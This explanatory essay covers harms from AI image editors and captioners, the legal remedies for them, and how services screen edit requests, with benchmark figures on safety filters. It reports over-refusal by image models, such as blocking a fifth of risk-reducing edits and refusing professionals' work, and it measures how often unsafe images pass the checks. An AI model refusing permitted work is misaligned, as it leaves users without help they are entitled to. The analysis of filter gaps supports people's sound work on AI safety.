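If an AI photo editor lightens a Black executive's skin in a company brochure, she will probably lose a defamation claim. The picture is false, but she would have to argue that looking paler lowers her in other people's eyes, and no court should want to accept that argument. She would have a better claim under the GDPR, which lets her ask the company to correct or delete the picture as inaccurate. To win compensation, she would have to prove that she suffered damage. The GDPR exempts purely personal activities, such as a friend making the same edit at home, but the exemption doesn't cover the company that runs the editor.

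Consumer law protects her only if she is the customer, or if advertising for the editor misled her. Tinder users whose faces the app altered were in a better position because they were customers as well as the people depicted. A company that promises to leave the rest of a picture "untouched" and then changes people's skin might also be misleading its customers. None of these laws deals well with the pattern across thousands of portraits. Discrimination law is about such patterns, but claimants would have to show that it applies to an image editor and that a lighter face counts as worse service.

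#### Insulting captions

Defamation law offers the least help with some of the most insulting outputs. The caption "An overweight woman bends over a cake" is true, and truth is a defence. A claim over the word "lazy" will usually fail too, because it is an opinion. Google's "Gorillas" label would also make a poor defamation case if only Jacky Alciné saw it in his own app, because someone else must receive the statement.

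Defamation law fits false captions and translations much better. When Facebook translated a Palestinian worker's "good morning" as "attack them", other people read a false and very damaging version of his words. Under American law, this would be close to deleting the "not" from a user's sentence, so Section 230 should give Facebook little protection. The worker would still need to show that the company had been careless, and he might not be able to prove that from one rare mistake.

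Under the GDPR, a false caption about a person can count as inaccurate data, but a complaint about a true but demeaning caption would have to rest on the vaguer duty of fairness. The AI Act bans some systems that use biometric data to infer race or sexual orientation, and this might cover a service that guesses either from a face. Consumer law mostly protects customers. A subscriber could complain that a company had oversold the accuracy of its news summaries, though a warning that summaries may contain mistakes would weaken the complaint. The person whom a summary falsely described may have no contract with anyone involved.

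#### Honest but false enhancements

Steven Grove, the gun-shop owner whom strangers mistook for the ICE agent in Minneapolis, has a plausible defamation claim against people who carelessly named him as the killer. He would have more trouble suing over the picture, because Grok generated a fictitious face and, as far as anyone has shown, did not attach his name to it. Section 230 would normally protect X from liability for its users' accusations.

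Alex Pretti's family would have a weaker case, even though the altered picture showing a gun in his hand was more damaging. American and English law don't recognise defamation of the dead, and the GDPR protects only the living. The person who sharpened the frame may also have believed that the gun was real, which would make carelessness harder to prove.

Consumer law might address the cause of such mistakes. If a company sells a "sharpen" button that invents objects, a regulator could treat the name as misleading. The company could respond by prominently warning users that the tool may add details the camera never recorded. If the warning were on the button, users would see it before they shared the picture, whereas a claim for damages comes only after the harm is done.

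## How transformation requests can be screened

A warning on a "sharpen" button won't stop a user who wants the harmful picture, so companies also screen requests. They use software to decide whether to carry out each request and whether to show the result. The software can mistakenly let a harmful edit through or block a harmless one (over-refusal).

### What four systems blocked

Yang and colleagues built a test set, EditSafetyBench, to study how image editors screen requests. Its 660 images, half of them unsafe, cover 11 kinds of risk, including hate, violence and spam. The researchers chose clear cases rather than borderline ones. They sent each image with nine instructions to Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, OpenAI's GPT Image 1 mini, and the hosted and local versions of Alibaba's Qwen editor.

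Three of the instructions were neutral, asking for better quality, natural brightness or a tighter crop. Three aimed to reduce risk, for instance by blurring private details. The other three had unsafe intent, such as making unsafe content more prominent. The table shows the share of requests that each system blocked.

| Request | Gemini | GPT | Qwen, hosted | Qwen, local |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe intent, any image | 87.1% | 81.6% | 7.2% | 0% |
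| Neutral edit, unsafe image | 24.2% | 22.4% | 12.0% | 0% |
| Risk-reducing edit, unsafe image | 20.2% | 20.5% | 11.0% | 0% |
| Neutral edit, safe image | 10.6% | 6.8% | 1.5% | 0% |

Gemini and GPT seem to have screened instructions much more than images. When the instruction had unsafe intent, each system blocked almost the same share of requests whether or not the image was safe. That isn't necessarily a fault, because an instruction to add something unsafe can justify a refusal whatever the image shows. Neutral edits are better evidence of how the systems screen images, because their wording gives no reason to refuse. Both systems carried out more than three-quarters of these edits on unsafe images.

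The clearest mistake is blocking a fifth of the edits that reduce risk. If an aid worker wants to blur the faces in a photo of an attack before publishing it, a refusal leaves her with the unblurred photo.

Sexual images were the exception, with GPT blocking 85.2% of all requests involving unsafe ones. Even if it blocked every request with unsafe intent, it must also have blocked at least 78% of the neutral and risk-reducing ones. Yang and colleagues credit nudity detectors, which companies have used for more than a decade. The detectors' success shows that a system can take the picture into account, but by the same arithmetic, GPT also refused more than half of the requests to make a sexual picture safer or cover part of it.

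GPT allowed 68.1% of requests for hateful images, slightly more than the 65.9% it allowed for safe images in the same category. A filter that ignored the images and blocked only the three unsafe instructions would have allowed 66.7%.

GPT's refusals may depend too much on how a request is worded. It refused one unsafe instruction every time but allowed another in a third of cases, although a moderation tool had scored the two as equally risky. Yang and colleagues suspect that words such as "inappropriate" trigger a refusal. Another possible reason is that the first instruction asked GPT to add something unsafe, while the second asked it to emphasise unsafe content, which a safe picture doesn't contain.

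### The dispute over neutral edits

Yang and colleagues count it as a success when a system refuses a neutral edit to an unsafe image, but they acknowledge that this is debatable. The argument for complying is similar to the one for OpenAI's transformation exception: the picture already exists, and the edit may do no new harm. But a better picture may spread further, for example when someone sharpens a sexual fake in order to circulate it, which is a reason to refuse.

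The right answer depends partly on the edit. Cropping adds nothing to a picture, but a request to "improve the image quality" may lead a generative editor to invent detail. The benchmark's overall figure for neutral edits combines both kinds of edit.

A system's score also depends on what counts as unsafe. The benchmark takes its categories from a 2022 OpenAI policy that listed politicians, protests and people with health problems among its risky subjects. A system could therefore improve its score by refusing to brighten a photo of a demonstration. GPT allowed 70.4% of requests involving unsafe political images and Gemini allowed 34.8%, but it isn't obvious that Gemini's stricter approach is better. For the same reason, a system that blocks 24% of neutral edits hasn't necessarily failed on the other 76%.

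The results have other limits. Google and OpenAI have since released newer image models. Yang and colleagues recorded only whether a system returned a picture, not whether the picture was harmful, and they didn't try disguised requests.

### What newer safety reports add

OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) reports how well rule-breaking images can be caught by checking the prompt, the image, or both. OpenAI generated 3,112 images from prompts designed to produce forbidden pictures, and an AI grader judged that 685 of them broke the rules. Checking the prompt would have caught 77.2% of the 685, checking the image 87.3%, and checking both 96.1%, leaving 27 undetected.

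If the two checks' misses had been independent, both would have missed 2.9% of the pictures (0.228 × 0.127). They actually both missed 3.9%, so they mostly missed different pictures. This is good evidence for checking at more than one point.

A slower mode of the model, which reasons before generating an image, produced images that broke the rules much less often, but the checks missed 12.5% of those it did produce. In both modes, 0.8–0.9% of all images broke the rules and passed both checks.

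For Images 2.5, OpenAI describes a "combined analysis of input images and prompts" that looks for malicious edits. Yang and colleagues call for this kind of joint check, which judges the source content and the instruction together. In tests with hostile prompts, an unsafe picture got through 1.09% of the time with one version of the model and 1.41% with the other. The rate for Images 2.0 on the same test was 1.64%, but the differences weren't statistically significant.

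Neither of OpenAI's reports includes separate results for edits or the number of harmless requests its checks block. That number matters because a company could eliminate unsafe pictures by refusing every request. Without this information, readers can't tell whether OpenAI has fixed the problems that Yang and colleagues found. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026) lists safety policies and filters but gives no figures for content safety.

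### Six points of control

A service can check a request at six points, and different information is available at each.

| Point of control | Information available | Sources of harm it can catch |
|---|---|---|
| Source content | What the upload shows | The input |
| Instruction | What the user typed | The instruction, if the words are harmful by themselves |
| Joint check | What the words would do to this picture | The input and the instruction, including harmful combinations |
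| Output | What the finished picture or text shows | The input, the instruction or the model, if the harm is visible |
| Comparison of output with source | What changed, and whether the user asked for it | The model |
| Publication | Who is posting the result, where, and what they write with it | The use, and anything that earlier checks missed |

Checking the source is best for material that no instruction could make acceptable, such as sexual images of children. For most other material, a system that checks only the source will also refuse acceptable requests, such as one from an aid worker who wants to blur faces.

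Checking only the instruction saves compute, since it can stop a request before the editor generates an image. But it misses ordinary instructions that are harmful only when applied to a particular picture. *UniSAFE* (2026), a set of safety tests for models that handle both images and text, includes such edits. In one example, a person in the source photo points a folded umbrella towards a passenger, and the instruction is to replace the object with a knife. The same instruction would be harmless in a photo of a cook holding a spoon. Other examples involve moving someone to a restricted area or removing an object that hides something. Predicting the harm before the edit requires checking the photo and the instruction together, although a check on the output may catch it later.

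An output filter checks only for the harms on its list. Microsoft offers businesses a filter that checks both requests and results for hate, sexual content, violence and self-harm, and grades each on four levels from safe to high. The hate category includes bullying and remarks about body size, so it covers many insulting captions. The filter has no category for lack of consent or for deception. Microsoft also rates fashion modelling and "racy display" as low-level sexual content, so a photo altered to show a stranger in a bikini would probably get the same rating as a swimwear advert.

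### Guardrails that follow a written policy

A guardrail is a model that checks whether content breaks the rules. Most guardrails learn a fixed set of rules in training, but a hospital and a primary school need different rules about pictures of wounds. A policy-adaptive guardrail reads a written policy along with each picture, so a service can change its rules without training a new model.

*Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (Piao, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tests guardrails on SafeEditBench, a set of about 60 pairs of images. Each pair contains an unsafe image and a version in which an image editor changed only the offending part, for example by turning a weapon into a camera. People labelled the images under five policies. The most permissive policy allows every image, while under the strictest, which prohibits even a kiss, 59% of the images are unsafe.

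For four of the policies, the score is F1, which combines two measures. Precision $P$ is the share of flagged images that really are unsafe, and recall $R$ is the share of unsafe images that the guardrail flags:

$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P + R}$$

Piao and colleagues used plain accuracy for the most permissive policy because no image is unsafe under it. In their main comparison, a model they had trained on similar pairs had the highest average over the five policies, 49.4 out of 100. A general model with no special safety training scored 48.7. Llama Guard, a safety model from Meta, scored 100 on the most permissive policy and 0 on three of the others, as a guardrail would if it called nearly everything safe.

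Even the better F1 scores can be misleading. Under the strictest policy, a guardrail that called every image unsafe would have a precision of 0.59 and a recall of 1, giving it an F1 of about 74, higher than any of the 11 models in the main comparison.

The test was deliberately hard, because two of the policies contradict common sense. Scores were higher under a policy close to ordinary social norms, with the best models reaching about 70. Piao and colleagues tested only guardrails that judge finished images, so their results don't show how well a guardrail would judge a photo together with an instruction. Still, a service shouldn't assume that a guardrail will apply an unusual rule just because it is in the policy.

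Yang and colleagues suggest combining such a guardrail with a separate judgement of the user's intent. The system could then blur a violent photo on request but refuse to make the violence more prominent. This would fix the clearest mistake in their results if the guardrail reliably follows its policy.

### Checking for consent

A photo and an editing instruction don't show whether the person depicted agreed to the edit, so no image filter can detect consent. A service has to get that information elsewhere or do without it.

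The simplest way to screen requests is to have users tick a box saying they have permission to edit the photo. This may make an honest user think twice, but it won't stop someone who is willing to lie. A service could instead compare the photo with a live picture of the user's face to check that users are editing photos of themselves, but this would mean collecting biometric data from people who only want a brighter selfie. It also wouldn't help with a group photo or a picture of a user's late husband.

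If the depicted person has an account, a social network can ask her directly for permission. Meta could have done this with the Instagram users whom people tagged in Muse Image, instead of leaving them to opt out. According to Android Authority, opting out didn't remove AI images that others had already made from a person's posts, so someone who learned of the feature by seeing such an image could only prevent new ones.

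If a service refuses edits that sexualise or degrade real people and allows harmless ones without asking about consent, a consent check is worthwhile only for edits in between, such as putting a named person in a realistic scene that never happened.

### Comparing the output with the source

Screening the request can't catch a change the user didn't ask for, such as lightened skin. An output filter will miss it too, because a light-skinned face isn't objectionable in itself. To detect the change, the service has to compare the output with the original photo.

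A check that compares an edited photo with the original can average the differences over a large area, where random errors mostly cancel out. Looking for individual pixels that differ doesn't work, because a generative editor redraws all of them. Encoding and decoding alone produce a typical error of 5 levels per pixel. If these errors were independent, the average error over a 100-by-100-pixel patch of cheek would be about $5/\sqrt{10{,}000} = 0.05$ levels. Neighbouring errors aren't fully independent, so the real figure is higher, but a cheek lightened by 10 levels should still be easy to detect.

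The instruction may require some of the change. If a user asks for a brighter photo, the face should get brighter along with everything else. A simple test subtracts the change in the background from the change in the face:

$$\Delta = (\text{face after} - \text{face before}) - (\text{wall after} - \text{wall before})$$

Suppose the wall behind a woman brightens by 12 levels and her face by 20. Then $\Delta$ is 8, and the editor has lightened her face more than the wall. This could be legitimate if the user asked for more light on her face, so the result should prompt a closer look rather than an automatic refusal. Detecting changes to the shape of a nose or a smile requires a model that compares faces. Such a model also makes mistakes, just as the AI judges in Seo and colleagues' audit overstated skin lightening.

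When the comparison finds an unrequested change, the service can copy the original pixels back, try again with a description of the features to keep, or tell the user. In November, Adobe (2026) added Quick Compare to Photoshop, which shows the edited picture beside the original. This helps careful users, but someone who asked for a dalmatian may check only the dalmatian and miss other changes. A short note such as "this edit also changed her teeth" would help them notice.

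### Publication and provenance marks

Keeping results private by default gives the user time to make that comparison before anyone else sees the picture. Someone who wants to humiliate a stranger can still share it, but sharing takes a separate step, which gives the service another chance to check. By then the service may have information that no image filter had. For example, a social network can detect that a man is posting an altered picture of a woman as a reply to her own photo, and it could hold such replies until she approves them. This would delay some friendly jokes, but it would have stopped much of what happened under women's photos on X in January 2026.

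A company can also attach a provenance mark, which records where a picture came from. C2PA is an open standard for storing this record in the file's metadata, the hidden fields that describe how the picture was made and edited. Adobe calls such records Content Credentials. SynthID, from Google DeepMind, is an invisible watermark in the picture itself. OpenAI uses both C2PA and SynthID for Images 2.5 because a screenshot loses the metadata, while a watermark often survives copying but can be read only with the right detector.

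These marks work poorly for judging edits. Google DeepMind says SynthID can show whether AI created or edited an image. A holiday photo with a stranger removed can therefore carry the same mark as a picture in which AI turned a phone into a gun. A missing mark is also weak evidence that AI wasn't used, since people can run open models at home and leave the marks out.

In November 2026, The New York Times told its freelancers not to use Photoshop 2027 on assignments, warning that its features could cause a photo's metadata to identify it as AI-generated without the photographer realising. *AI labels in Photoshop 2027 and The New York Times' restriction* (2026) explains that Adobe's apps add a label when someone uses certain generative tools. Users can't turn this label off, even if they have turned off the optional Content Credentials. The label may record whether AI made the whole picture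 or modified it, but not whether the modification was misleading.

The newspaper's reaction also shows that labels can be useful. Harrison Dupré reports that the paper already barred freelancers from submitting anything that generative AI had "generated, modified or enhanced". A label that nobody can switch off helps an editor enforce that rule. It helps ordinary viewers less, because in most countries the platform decides whether to display it. Since September 2025, China has required platforms to look for such labels and show a notice.

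### False alarms in a million requests

Yang and colleagues also tried the nine instructions on 200 ordinary photos. Gemini blocked 88.8% of the requests with unsafe intent and 3.6% of the others, while GPT blocked 68.5% and 0.7%, respectively. Companies don't publish the share of requests that are unsafe, but if it were 0.5%, a service that received a million requests would get 5,000 unsafe ones and 995,000 harmless ones.

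| | At Gemini's rates | At GPT's rates |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe requests stopped | 4,440 | 3,425 |
| Unsafe requests let through | 560 | 1,575 |
| Harmless requests blocked | About 35,800 | About 6,970 |
| Share of blocked requests that were unsafe | 11% | 33% |

Although Gemini's error rate on harmless requests is low, about eight of every nine people it blocked would have done nothing wrong. This happens because harmless requests are so much more common. If $\pi$ is the share of requests that are unsafe, $s$ the share of those that the system stops, and $f$ the share of harmless requests that it blocks, then the share of blocked requests that were unsafe is

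$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1 - \pi) f}$$

If only 0.05% of requests were unsafe, this would fall to about 1% at Gemini's rates.

At Gemini's rates, a service would stop 1,015 more unsafe requests than at GPT's, but it would also block about 28,900 more harmless ones, or about 28 for each extra unsafe request stopped. Making 28 people crop their photos with another tool is easily worth it to prevent one sexual fake of a real woman, but probably not to prevent one mildly rude caption. A service should therefore set a stricter threshold for sexual edits than for jokes.

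The estimates are rough. GPT's 0.7% is about eight refusals in 1,200 requests, so its true rate could easily be half that or nearly double. Both systems would catch fewer unsafe requests if users disguised them.

Over-refusal also affects some users more than others. On safe images from the benchmark's risky categories, Gemini blocked 10.9% of neutral and risk-reducing requests, three times its rate for ordinary photos, and GPT blocked 7.0%, ten times its rate. People who work with these images, such as nurses and war historians, would get far more refusals than the average user. In *Nano Banana Pro*, a thread on Google's developer forum, people who make fashion and swimwear adverts complain that the filters block their work, and one says that even a fully clothed couple on a motorcycle triggered them. These complaints are anecdotal, but they fit the pattern.

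A second check could reduce the false alarms. At Gemini's rates, the system would flag about 40,300 of the million requests, so a slower and more careful model would need to examine only 4% of the traffic. If that model cleared 90% of the harmless requests and wrongly cleared 5% of the unsafe ones, the service would stop 4,218 unsafe requests and block only about 3,600 harmless ones. The 90% and 5% figures are hypothetical, and the second check would not catch the 560 unsafe requests that the system never flagged.

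### Four requests from upload to publication

A picture editor uploads a head-and-shoulders photo of a politician and asks for a taller version. The source and the instruction are both harmless. A joint check can detect that the photo stops at her chest, so the software will have to invent the rest of her body and clothing. The service could request a wider photo or offer a plain background instead.

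If the service goes ahead with extending a photo, an output filter would probably stop nudity but might pass a bare midriff as ordinary clothing. Comparing the two versions can confirm that the original part hasn't changed, but there is nothing to compare the new part against. The best the service can do is outline the area it invented. An outline around everything below the old edge would have made it much harder for Nine News to overlook the bare midriff added to Georgie Purcell's photo. An AI label in the file's metadata would also have helped the staff, but not viewers, because television doesn't show metadata.

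Suppose a man uploads a photo of a stranger, a woman at a bus stop, and asks to change her outfit. If he asks for a bikini, the joint check should refuse, because the edit would sexualise a real person and the service can't trust anything he says about her consent. If he asks for a yellow raincoat, it should comply, and the comparison should then confirm that the editor changed her coat without reshaping her waist.

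A nudity filter wouldn't catch a request to remove a woman's headscarf from a photo, so the service needs a written rule against removing religious dress from real people and a guardrail that follows it. Guardrails did badly with unfamiliar policies in SafeEditBench, so the service should test its guardrail on this rule. It should also keep the edited image private by default, in case the checks miss something.

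*Sharpening a news photo.* A reporter uploads a blurred frame from a video of a shooting. A check of the source image may flag violence, but refusing would be wrong because she has a good reason to look closely. The joint check should instead send the request to traditional sharpening, which can't invent an object.

If a generative editor alters the photo, checks on the result are weak. An output filter may flag a gun, but guns are common in news photos, and comparing the result with the original may not reveal that the gun was invented. The service should warn the user that the detail may be invented, and the user should publish the original frame.

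Suppose a pupil uploads a photo of a classmate eating lunch alone and asks for a funny caption. Neither the photo nor the request is a reason to refuse by itself. The joint check can detect that the joke would be about a real person, probably a child, and direct the model to joke about the canteen instead. An output check should assess the caption together with the photo, since "Squad goals" looks friendly by itself but mocks a girl who is eating alone.

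Even a mild caption can hurt the girl if the pupil posts it in a group chat where people already mock her. The AI service may have no access to that chat, and the company that runs the chat might learn of the post only if the girl or a friend reports it. The company therefore needs to let users report pictures that break no rule about nudity or hate, and it needs a person to read the reports.
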